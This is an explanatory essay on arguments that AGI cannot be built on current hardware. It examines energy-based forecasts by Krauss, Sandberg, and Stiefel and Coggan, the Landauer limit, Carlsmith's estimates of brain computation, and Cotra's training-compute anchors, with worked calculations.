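# Arguments that AGI cannot be built on current hardware, and what they assume about technological change

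## What it means to say AGI cannot be built with today's technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do about everything a human mind can do. Researchers disagree about how close it is and what would count as having built it. Some argue that it is out of reach because existing computers or AI methods fall short of what it needs. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss based this argument on the electricity computers use, in an essay that Sandberg (2016) quoted and disputed in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*. The computer scientist Tim Dettmers based it on the limits of chips in the blog post *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025). Other writers start from the number of calculations a brain performs, or from what current AI models fail to learn.

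All of these arguments compare what AGI needs with what technology can supply, and most then move from the present to the future. That last move is easy to miss, so it helps to write the steps out. Call the chips, machines, energy supply and AI methods that an argument treats as available its *technological base*. Call what AGI needs the *requirement*, R, and what the base can supply the *capacity*, C. Then:

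1. AGI requires at least R of something (computation, energy, or a method with some particular ability).
2. The present technological base supplies at most C of it.
3. C is less than R.
4. So nobody can build AGI on the present technological base.

If the first three lines are true, the fourth follows. But it follows only for the present base, and engineers replace that base every few years. Anyone who wants to conclude that AGI will not exist by some year Y has to add a premise:

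5. The technological base will not close the gap between C and R before year Y.
6. So nobody will build AGI before year Y.

Premise 5 is a forecast about technology, and the evidence for lines 1 to 3 does not support it. It needs separate evidence about how fast chips improve, how many the world can make and power, and how quickly researchers find more efficient methods. Krauss and Dettmers both recognize this. Krauss extrapolated a rate of improvement, and Dettmers maintains that the chips used for AI have stopped improving in any way that matters. Sandberg's first reply to Krauss also addresses the underlying assumption, saying that few AI developers, if any, think the field must stay with current computer architectures. Weak versions of the argument go from line 4 to line 6 without defending premise 5.

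Lines 1 and 2 also have a problem. The argument works only if R is the minimum that *any* AGI would need and C is a maximum. The human brain cannot establish that minimum, because it shows only that a certain amount of energy and computation is enough for human intelligence. A system built differently might need less. Sandberg treats the brain's energy use as proof only that systems that efficient can exist.

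In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that computation, data and algorithms can plausibly keep improving at their recent rates. They limit this claim to the five years up to 2030 because they do not think they can make well-informed estimates much beyond that. The same limit applies to anyone who defends premise 5 by arguing against continued progress. Someone who says the gap will still be open in 2050 needs grounds that cover two more decades.

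### Two old claims about atomic power

In a well-known case from physics, a statement was true of existing machines but not of later ones. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Britain that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments that fired protons at nuclei, which repel protons because both are positively charged. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, even fast particles hit a nucleus only about once in a million tries. Running the beam therefore took far more energy than the hits released. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, points out that Rutherford was right about proton beams.

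Within days, as Shah and colleagues recount, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of using neutrons. A neutron has no charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If each nucleus that a neutron struck released more neutrons, the reaction would keep itself going without a beam. Physicists in Chicago had such a reaction running by the end of 1942.

The narrow claim had already become a broad one on its way into print. A New Zealand newspaper, in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), reported two days after the speech that experiments had proved the hope of atomic energy to be moonshine, with no word about protons. (Rutherford's own phrasing invited this. Backreaction also cites a historian, John Jenkin, who thinks Rutherford suspected that neutrons might work and talked the idea down because he feared a weapon.)

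The second claim is that nobody can build a practical atomic car. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) quotes a 2008 passage in which the psychologist Steven Pinker lists nuclear-powered automobiles among the futuristic staples of his childhood that never arrived. The claim was true of the reactors of the 1950s, and it has stayed true through seventy years of better reactors. Any reactor close to people needs heavy shielding, because neutrons and gamma rays go straight through thin walls. A different method avoided Rutherford's obstacle, but this one comes with the task itself. A shortfall in today's computers raises the same question of whether a different method could avoid it or every method would face it.

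### Four claims that people run together

"AGI is infeasible" can mean at least four things, and the evidence that would overturn each of them is different.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible on the machines now installed | "No data centre running today could host an AGI." | An AGI running in one of them, or a sound estimate that puts R below the capacity of the largest |
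| Infeasible on present designs built in greater numbers | "However many of today's chips a company ordered, it could never power or pay for enough." | A costing that shows enough of those chips within a power supply and a budget that somebody could obtain |
| Infeasible by a stated date | "AGI will not exist by 2040." | AGI before 2040; until then, measured trends that would close the gap sooner count against it |
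| Impossible in principle | "No digital computer, however fast, can think as a person does." | One AGI on a digital computer, at any date and any cost |

If the claim of impossibility is true, the other three are true as well. If present designs would fail in any number, the machines already installed fail too. These are the only such implications in the table. If today's data centres fall short, more of the same chips might still be enough, and neither shortfall determines what will exist in 2040. The date claim can also be true while the two claims about machines are false, because the computers might already be big enough but researchers might take until 2041 to work out how to use them.

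Improvements in chips matter a great deal when forecasting whether AGI will exist by 2040, but they have no bearing on a claim that AGI is impossible, so falling chip prices don't answer a philosopher's objection. It is also a mistake to defend a forecast with a philosopher's objection and then, when someone challenges the philosophy, fall back on the claim that current machines can't do it.

Walsh, a computer scientist, clearly separates two such claims. He argues that machines will probably never set off a runaway growth in their own intelligence, which some writers call the singularity, but in the same paper he predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years. Readers who know only that he is sceptical of the singularity could easily assume, wrongly, that he also doubts AI will surpass human intelligence.

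### The units, and one worked example

Most arguments about hardware use a few units. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on non-integer numbers. FLOP measures the amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed in operations per second, much like kilometres and kilometres per hour. Writers often confuse the two, so it is worth checking which one they mean.

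The distinction matters because an AI system uses computation in two ways. *Training* is the computation that produces the model, measured as a total in FLOP. *Inference* is the computation used each time someone runs the model, and a machine needs a certain number of FLOP/s to keep pace with a person. Shah and colleagues cite an analysis that found a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP technically feasible by 2030, about ten thousand times the size of the run that produced GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. A machine working at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would need about 6,300 years to complete that run. A computer fast enough to run a system may therefore be far too slow to train it, so an argument that compares a brain's speed with a computer's addresses only inference.

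An order of magnitude is a factor of ten; a gap of six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million. Technologies that improve at a steady percentage rate have a doubling time, and ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or roughly three orders of magnitude. If capacity doubles every T years and the requirement stays fixed, the time to close the gap is

years = T × log<sub>2</sub>(R / C).

Because of the logarithm, a gap that sounds absurdly large can close within a working lifetime. An error in T also changes the answer more than a proportionally equal error in R, since doubling R adds only one doubling time to the answer, while doubling T doubles it.

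Energy per operation is a chip's power in watts divided by its speed in FLOP/s. Sandberg lists the Nvidia Titan X, a graphics processor of the mid-2010s, at 6.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s and 250 watts, which comes to 4 × 10<sup>-11</sup> joules per operation. If running an AGI takes 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, the median of one collection of brain estimates that Sandberg mentions, it would need about 160,000 of these processors running at peak speed and drawing 40 megawatts. Chips have improved since, so this calculation doesn't describe the hardware of 2026.

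A brain runs on about 20 watts. The processors would use two million times as much, so matching the brain would take 21 doublings in efficiency. Sandberg cites Koomey's law, a historical trend in which the energy used per operation halves every 1.57 years. At that pace the processors would match the brain in 33 years, or in 66 years at half the pace.

Forty megawatts is not much for a data centre. The analysis that Shah and colleagues cite expects single campuses of 1,000 to 5,000 megawatts to be available by 2030. On these assumptions, the old processors, bought in bulk, would already have had enough speed and enough power to run the system. The 33-year figure applies only to running it on as little energy as a brain uses, which the definition of AGI does not require. Reporting the result as "today's chips are two million times too inefficient for AGI" would therefore be misleading, although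 the number is correct.

### How the definition of AGI moves the requirement

Conditions of this kind do get into definitions, though, and when they do R moves with them, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

Shah and colleagues define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Excluding physical tasks makes the requirement easier to meet, and so does the phrase "wide range", because a system can qualify even if it fails at a few tasks that are very hard for machines. If the definition said "every task", the hardest task would determine R.

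Other definitions include cost. Shah and colleagues quote one from a 2021 forecast, under which AGI is software that matches any person at nearly every cognitive task, for no more than it would cost to pay that person. The large surveys of AI researchers since 2016 have used a stricter standard, under which unaided machines must accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

If someone found software that made the 40-megawatt machine think as well as a person, the machine would meet a definition of AGI based on ability alone. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $4,000 an hour, not counting the processors. That is a hundred times the wage of a worker who earns $40 an hour. Closing that gap would take between six and seven halvings in energy cost, or a little over ten years at the pace of Koomey's law. With the same machine and the same guess about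 the brain, the wait is therefore zero, ten or 33 years, depending on whether AGI has to match a person's ability, wage or energy use.

Requiring AGI to do physical work changes which resources it needs as well as how much. Dettmers insists on including physical work, and criticizes AGI forecasters for leaving out both physical tasks and the resources the system would consume. R then covers robot bodies and training data about how objects behave when a machine handles them, which Dettmers considers too expensive to collect. More FLOP/s cannot replace either. The system must also compute quickly, because a robot that drops a glass has a fraction of a second to react, while a program can take all night to prove a theorem.

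All of these definitions are legitimate, but they suit different questions. The inclusive ones suit questions about the whole labour market, and the cognitive ones suit questions about research, software or security, where a system that can't do physical work could still do a great deal. Readers make a mistake when they take a writer's proof that AGI is infeasible under a demanding definition and apply it to a modest one. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that AGI in their sense will exist by 2030, while Dettmers holds that AGI in his sense will never exist. Their definitions differ enough that they could both be right.

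## The argument from the brain's energy use

In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Krauss (2015), in *What, Me Worry?*, answered that he did not share most of the common fears about them, and that they were unlikely to rival human consciousness in the near term. He supported the second claim with a short calculation:

1. A computer with the storage and processing power of a human mind, using the electronics of the day, would draw more than 10 terawatts (10<sup>13</sup> watts). That is within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using.
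2. A brain runs on about 10 watts, so the computer would need 10<sup>12</sup> times as much.
3. Over the previous decade, the computation a machine delivers per watt had doubled about every three years.
4. A factor of 10<sup>12</sup> is about 40 doublings, and 40 doublings at three years each take 120 years.

The formula from the previous section gives a date of about 2135 when the gap is measured as the computer's power consumption divided by the brain's.

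Krauss could imagine no obstacle in principle to thinking machines, apart from the logistics and the need for a new way of computing, and he wondered when a machine would first win a Nobel Prize. He thought a new way of computing would be needed to double efficiency 40 times in a row, because each doubling already requires a fairly radical change in technology. His claim is therefore a forecast. It assumes that efficiency will go on doubling every three years, which he took from recent data, and that a thinking machine cannot be built until it can run on about as little power as a brain. He gave no reason for the second assumption, which accounts for most of the 120 years.

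### Was three years the right doubling time?

Sandberg thought Krauss had the rate wrong and cited Koomey's law, under which computing's energy efficiency doubles every 1.57 years. At that rate, the same gap takes 63 years to close, and the date moves from 2135 to 2078.

Krauss was closer on this point. The 1.57-year doubling time is an average over the whole computer age. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Jonathan Koomey revisited his data and found that after 2000, efficiency at full output doubled only every 2.6 years. Until about then, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage each time they shrank it, so smaller transistors also used less power. Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of that trend. He found faster progress in "typical use", but those gains come from computers wasting less energy while idle, which would be little help to a machine that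 is rarely idle.

More than a decade of further data now exists. The efficiency figures depend on how many bits a chip uses for each number, because arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy. The Green500 list ranks supercomputers by efficiency on a standard test that uses 64-bit numbers. Its leader in August 2015, a Japanese machine called Shoubu, delivered 7.03 billion FLOP/s per watt. Its leader in June 2026, a French machine, delivered 73.28 billion (TOP500, 2026). Efficiency rose by a factor of 10.4 in just under 11 years, or one doubling every 3.2 years. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives a doubling time of 3.0 years between 2010 and 2023 for AI chips working in 32-bit numbers.

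So at a fixed precision Krauss's rate held up almost exactly, but AI developers did better by lowering the precision. The Titan X of 2015 used 40 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 32-bit operation, and at Krauss's rate this would have fallen to about 3 picojoules by 2026. Nvidia's H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, based on the efficiency given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100 is no longer the newest chip, but eight of the ten most efficient supercomputers on the June 2026 list use it or its close relative, the GH200. It improves on the Titan X by a factor of 56, which is nearly six doublings, compared with fewer than four at Krauss's rate. Part of that gain came from using shorter numbers and circuits built specially for them, and 16 bits can be halved only a few more times.

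### Where the ten terawatts come from

Krauss did not explain how he arrived at 10 terawatts, so Sandberg worked backwards from the energy each operation uses. He estimated that the world's computers, many of them old and inefficient, use an average of about 25 nanojoules per operation. At that rate, 10 terawatts can power 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second.

This is a very high figure for a brain. Among the estimates Sandberg had collected earlier, the only one similarly high came from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argued that the brain's computing elements far outnumber its neurons and might include individual protein molecules. Sandberg found such a high figure hard to reconcile with the fact that graphics chips could already transcribe speech tolerably well. Transcribing speech is a small part of a brain's work, but he doubted that it was as small as one part in a hundred billion.

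The power needed also depends on the choice of computer. A Titan X used 625 times less energy per operation than Sandberg's average machine. On those chips, even 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second would have taken 16 gigawatts instead of 10 terawatts. If Krauss did have average computers in mind, then about nine of his 40 doublings, or 28 years, were improvements already available in consumer chips.

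A lower estimate of the brain's computing speed, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, is also within the range that researchers have defended. About 160 Titan X cards would supply it at peak speed, and they would draw 40 kilowatts. That is 2,000 times the power of a 20-watt brain, a gap of 11 doublings. The table compares this with Krauss's figures and the 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s example from the previous section.

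| Assumed computation and hardware | Power in 2015 | Gap | Doublings | Years at 3 per doubling | Years at 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss (about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on average computers) | 10 TW | 10<sup>12</sup> | 40 | 120 | 63 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s on Titan X cards | 40 MW | 2 million | 21 | 63 | 33 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on Titan X cards | 40 kW | 2,000 | 11 | 33 | 17 |

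(Krauss's row assumes a 10-watt brain and the others a 20-watt one, a difference of one doubling.)

The dates range from 2032 to 2135, and that spread depends less on the rate of progress than on the guess about the brain and the choice of machine. Sandberg objected that if you assume a number of operations and then calculate the energy they need, you can get any answer you want. Engineers have had the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (2018), which presents a design for a space probe carrying a human-level AI, estimates that simulating a brain would take between 10 and 10<sup>11</sup> watts.

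### What physics says about the brain's computation

Thermodynamics offers a way to limit the guessing. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. An operation that loses information in this way is *irreversible*. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, the Landauer limit is about 3.0 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules.

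Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by this limit and concluded that a brain can do at most 1.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> irreversible operations per second. He mistakenly put the limit at 1.3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, which is what the formula gives with the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural one. The correct maximum is about 6.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second, or half that for the 10-watt brain Krauss assumed.

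Krauss's implied 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second is below the ceiling. But at Sandberg's round figure of one nanojoule per operation for good graphics chips, 10 terawatts would power 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. A 10-watt brain could not carry out that many if each operation erased even a single bit. The 10-terawatt figure therefore makes sense only for less efficient computers.

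The limit is a weak guide to what the brain actually does, though. Sandberg also derived a floor from a simple model in which a neuron loses roughly one bit of information each time it fires. If 10<sup>11</sup> neurons each fire about once a second, the brain erases 10<sup>11</sup> bits per second, and the minimum power needed for that is less than a billionth of a watt. The ceiling is almost eleven orders of magnitude above that floor.

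Chips are also far from the limit. The H100 uses 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation, about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit, which leaves room for energy efficiency to double up to 28 more times. The real room is smaller because an ordinary chip erases many bits in each operation. But the limit is lower for a colder computer, and a reversible computer, which avoids erasing bits, could in theory go below it. Sandberg warns that correcting errors in reversible computers also takes energy.

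### How much power a machine may use

As the 40-megawatt example showed, an AGI can use more power than a brain, up to whatever its builders can obtain and pay for. Replacing 10 watts with that amount in the formula changes Krauss's result a great deal.

If a machine would need 10 terawatts today and efficiency doubles every three years, as Krauss assumes, it would take 120 years to reach the brain's 10 watts. If the machine can instead use one gigawatt, the size of the smaller data-center campuses that forecasters expect by 2030, the required improvement falls from a factor of 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>4</sup>, which takes 13 doublings, or 40 years. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $100,000 an hour. To compete with a worker who earns $40 an hour, it could use no more than 400 kilowatts, which would take 25 doublings, or 74 years, to reach. That is still 40,000 times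 the power a brain uses, so the machine could compete on electricity cost while being far less efficient than a brain.

If the estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is right, there was no energy gap to close in 2015. Powering the 160 graphics cards would have cost $4 an hour. The obstacle would then have been that nobody knew what program to run on them.

Developers have bought more power instead of waiting for better chips. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more efficient each year, and reports that demand for computation has grown faster.

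### Must a machine do as much computing as a brain?

Every calculation above assumes that an AGI has to carry out about as many operations as a brain. Sandberg's most important reply to Krauss was that it doesn't have to. Even when imitating neurons, the amount of computation depends on the level of detail. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP for each millisecond of simulated time. A simpler model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13, and may be enough to reproduce the neuron's behaviour. Special-purpose hardware can save another factor of ten or a hundred.

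An AI that does not imitate neurons might save much more energy. Sandberg's example is sorting a list of a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds. The person's brain does an enormous amount of work in that hour, almost none of it necessary for sorting. Nobody knows how much of human thinking is like this, and the sorting example can't show that general intelligence is also possible with far less work than the brain does.

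In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure. But they argue that it must do the same amount of computation, and that "clever" programs cannot substitute for it. They compare a car and an ox, which work differently but need the same energy to pull a cart a given distance.

Their estimate starts from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail. Simulating one second in the life of 10 million neurons took a supercomputer more than eight hours at 270 kilowatts. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so Stiefel and Coggan scale the power up to 2.7 gigawatts, and then multiply by 30,000 because the simulation ran that much slower than life. They put the results into what they call the Erasi equation:

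E<sub>ASI</sub> = E<sub>brain</sub> × f × G × s

Here E<sub>brain</sub> is 12 watts, f is the number of times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation, G is the number of human brains the machine must outdo, and s is the factor by which it must outdo them. The estimate uses 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> for f, and 3 for s because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. If the machine must surpass all eight billion people together, it needs 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts. If it must surpass only one person, it needs 9.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

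Stiefel and Coggan put f at 9 × 10<sup>8</sup>, but their own data give 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup> (2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts). The error makes their final figures four times too large, which hardly matters at such a scale. The more relevant case for AGI is a machine equal to one person, with G and s both set to 1. The corrected estimate for that machine is about 80 terawatts, eight times Krauss's figure. Stiefel and Coggan regard their estimate of f as a lower bound because the simulation leaves out many processes in real cells.

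The Landauer limit supports the opposite conclusion. The simulation occupied about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s of the supercomputer's capacity. Scaled up to a human brain running in real time, that is about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, while a 12-watt brain cannot erase more than about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. Supercomputers rarely reach their peak speed, but even at 5 percent of it, the low end of the range that Epoch AI cites for ordinary supercomputer work, the simulation would do about five times as many operations as the brain could if each of the brain's operations erased a bit. Most of the simulation's arithmetic must therefore be overhead from representing cells on a digital computer. Stiefel and Coggan could answer that the brain computes with continuous quantities, as they suspect it does, and that counting erased bits therefore doesn't measure its computation. But then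 counting digital operations is a poor measure of it too, and f depends on that count.

The comparison with the ox and the car fails for a related reason. The energy needed to pull a cart depends on force and distance, whatever does the pulling, but the number of steps needed to sort a list depends on the method. A bad method can take thousands of times more steps than a good one.

Stiefel and Coggan allow that a machine that reproduced the brain's workings without the exact biology might be 1,000 times more efficient than the simulation. That would bring their 80 terawatts down to 80 gigawatts, which is still 80 times the one gigawatt available. They say that a saving of this size would not solve the problem, and their equation supports this for a machine that has to outthink all of humanity at once. But for a machine that has to match only one person, the remaining gap could close in 19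 years at Krauss's rate of progress.

Unlike Krauss, who measured a trend and extended it, Stiefel and Coggan give no rate of progress. They say that superintelligence is possible in principle but highly unlikely in the foreseeable future on current computer architectures, and they set aside quantum computers as too limited and optical ones as too small an improvement. They don't ask how efficient ordinary chips will be in 20 or 40 years, so they don't support the step from present machines to future ones.

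Some philosophers use energy to argue more broadly against *substrate independence*, the view that thinking is a kind of information processing that could go on in any suitable material, such as neurons or silicon. They point out that information processing takes energy and that the amount depends on the material, and they conclude that thinking depends on the material too. This is true if it means only that the material affects how much energy thinking takes, and it gives engineers a reason to build chips that work more like neurons. But it does not follow that silicon can't think. A data centre that needs a million times a brain's power can still run if someone pays for the electricity, though supplying that much power would be a serious problem for a robot that has to carry its own battery.

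## How much computation human-level intelligence needs

Krauss's figure of 10 terawatts depended on a guess about how much computing a brain does, and a different guess moved his date by decades. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives more careful estimates of how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report. Open Philanthropy, a foundation trying to work out when advanced AI might arrive, published it.

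Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he put the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed at under 10 percent. He describes his calculations as back-of-the-envelope, and they assume that the machine has enough memory and internal communication. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, but they still settle part of the argument about hardware.

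### Counting signals at synapses

The most common method starts from how neurons communicate. A neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, which travels to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. Each synapse then pushes the next neuron's voltage up or down a little. If that push is the brain's basic operation, its computing speed is the number of pushes per second times the cost of each:

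1. The brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes reach synapses every second.
3. Reproducing the effect of one spike at one synapse takes 1 to 100 FLOP.
4. The total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

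Many older estimates assumed an average of 10 or even 100 spikes a second per neuron. Electrodes tend to pick up the busiest cells, which encourages such overestimates. Carlsmith gives more weight to the energy that firing requires. By one calculation, an average of just 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

The amount of computation per spike is much less certain. The low estimate of 1 FLOP corresponds to a single addition, in which the synapse's strength changes the receiving neuron's voltage. The number representing that strength doesn't have to be precise, since one study found that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The high estimate of 100 FLOP also covers the rise and fade of a synapse's effect over some milliseconds, which one engineer puts at 40 FLOP, and learning.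 Carlsmith adds nothing for the brain's slower chemical signals. They matter to thought, but most act on whole groups of cells, and neurons release them far less often than they fire.

The method also assumes that an idle synapse needs no computation. Some simulations update every synapse every millisecond, which takes 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates a second. That is at least a thousand times the number of spikes that arrive, so nearly all the updates are to synapses that have received no spike.

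At least nine published estimates multiply the number of synapses by firing rates in this way, and they range from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in their shared assumption about what counts as an operation would make all of them wrong.

### How much of a neuron matters

A synapse count leaves out how a neuron's inputs determine whether it fires. Neuroscientists model this process in many ways, and Carlsmith estimated how much computation several of these models would need for a whole brain.

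| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons |
|---|---|
| The simple rule used in artificial neural networks, applied every 10 milliseconds | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking model | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model of currents through the membrane | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| A deep neural network trained to imitate one cell of the cortex | 10<sup>21</sup> |
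| The detailed biophysical model which that network imitates | perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> |

The jump in estimated computation after the Hodgkin–Huxley model comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of one cortical cell, and needed seven layers to do it accurately. When they removed the currents through one type of receptor from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The seven-layer network uses about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s for each cell.

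Dettmers had reached almost the same total five years earlier. In a 2015 blog post, he counted the computations that dendrites and other parts of a neuron might perform and arrived at 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer of 2013, by his estimate, reached only 0.58 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on practical work. His total was nearly two million times higher, a gap of 21 doublings.

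His figure is a million times Carlsmith's central one, and whether to believe it depends mostly on how much computation dendrites add. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time and now runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested a reason why they should add little. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs and then applies a firing rule that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If it instead has ten branches that each sum 100 inputs and apply their own rule, and the cell body combines the ten results, the total rises only to 1,120. A neuron cannot have more branches than inputs, so even the most elaborate one would need about 11 times as much computation as the simple one.

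That argument is incomplete because it compares the computation needed for a single update, while the synapse count includes computation only for spikes. If each branch must apply its rule every millisecond, having 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could raise the estimated computation by about that factor.

A more basic objection to every estimate that starts from simulating cells is that the computation needed to imitate a neuron's chemistry on a digital chip may be a poor measure of how much useful computing the neuron does. As Carlsmith points out, predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, but that doesn't mean a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing how much a neuron computes by teaching a living cortical neuron a task that their seven-layer network can do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for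 the high estimates.

Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in 2008 that estimates of the computation needed to simulate a whole brain depend heavily on the level of detail. They estimated that tracking only the average activity of groups of neurons would take 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, tracking individual spikes 10<sup>18</sup>, tracking the cells' metabolism 10<sup>25</sup>, and following the random behaviour of single molecules 10<sup>43</sup>. When they polled a workshop on brain simulation, most participants thought the necessary level lay somewhere between spikes and metabolism. The participants were not a random sample, and they were discussing how to copy a brain, which is harder than matching what it can do.

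The brain's energy use sets an upper limit on the range. By the Landauer calculation in the previous section, a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. The metabolic and molecular figures are far above that, so most of the arithmetic they include is probably overhead, as in the Blue Brain simulation. Carlsmith thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the energy limit, though he does not consider the argument conclusive.

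The small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* gives some sense of how little these estimates settle. It has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with Hodgkin–Huxley models would take under 4 × 10<sup>8</sup> FLOP/s, which a phone can supply. Yet as of Carlsmith's report, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations, because researchers didn't know enough about what the neurons do.

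### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach starts from what a piece of brain tissue does rather than from its cells. The roboticist Hans Moravec chose the retina because its job is fairly well known. It takes in light through about 100 million receptor cells and sends a processed image along a million nerve fibres. In 1988 he estimated that a computer could do the same job with 10<sup>9</sup> calculations a second. He multiplied this by 100,000 to get 10<sup>14</sup> for the whole brain.

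For Moravec, then, biological detail matters only if it affects the tissue's output. He also had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per unit of tissue as the retina, and that he had correctly identified what the retina does. Both assumptions are open to doubt. Some prominent kinds of dendritic computation don't occur in the retina at all, and the deep networks that now predict neurons' firing most closely use at least 10<sup>7</sup> FLOP/s per cell. For the retina's million output cells, that comes to 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina, and the same scaling would put the brain at 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith treats such results as weak evidence, since a model that uses less computation might predict the cells' firing just as well.

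Estimates based on working AI systems have been lower. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler compared networks for recognizing images, transcribing speech and translating text with the parts of the brain that do similar work, and concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would probably match the whole brain. The research group AI Impacts started instead from how fast signals move around the brain. It assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as a few real computers, and got between 10<sup>16</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

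As Sandberg argued against Krauss, a machine may need less computation than a brain, so none of these methods gives the minimum for AGI. But Paul Christiano, another of the foundation's advisers, expected that the brain does at least some tasks nearly as efficiently as possible, and that these tasks take up most of its resources. Nobody has shown that such tasks exist, but if he is right, a machine that has to do everything a person can do could not use much less computation than a brain.

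### Running a mind and producing one

Every figure so far is for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. An image classifier called ResNet-152 uses about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP to label a picture, but training it took about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, a billion times as much.

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used his work to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. Her 2020 report compared training with several processes in biology and machine learning, which she called *biological anchors*. She weighted each anchor, then estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation. Three kinds of anchor show how widely the estimates differ.

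A person learns an adult's skills in about 30 years, or 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in that time. Training a machine would take about the same amount of computation if it could learn as efficiently as a child, who starts with whatever evolution has built in.

The computation needed to train a large network is the computation needed to run it for one second, times the number of practice attempts, times the length of each attempt in seconds. That length is the *horizon*, the time a system must act before it can tell whether it did well. Suppose a network runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and needs 10<sup>13</sup> attempts, roughly the number of word fragments developers use to train a large language model. Training then takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with a horizon of one second and 3 × 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP with a horizon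 of one year.

If developers had to repeat the evolutionary search that produced human brains, they might need as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of animal life have performed. Cotra estimated this at about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, nearly all of it in nematodes, tiny worms that have few neurons each but vastly outnumber other animals.

The lifetime and evolution figures are 17 orders of magnitude apart because they differ in what they assume a developer already has. The lifetime figure takes as given a system that can learn, as a child's brain can, while the evolution figure includes the computation of every generation it took to produce such a brain.

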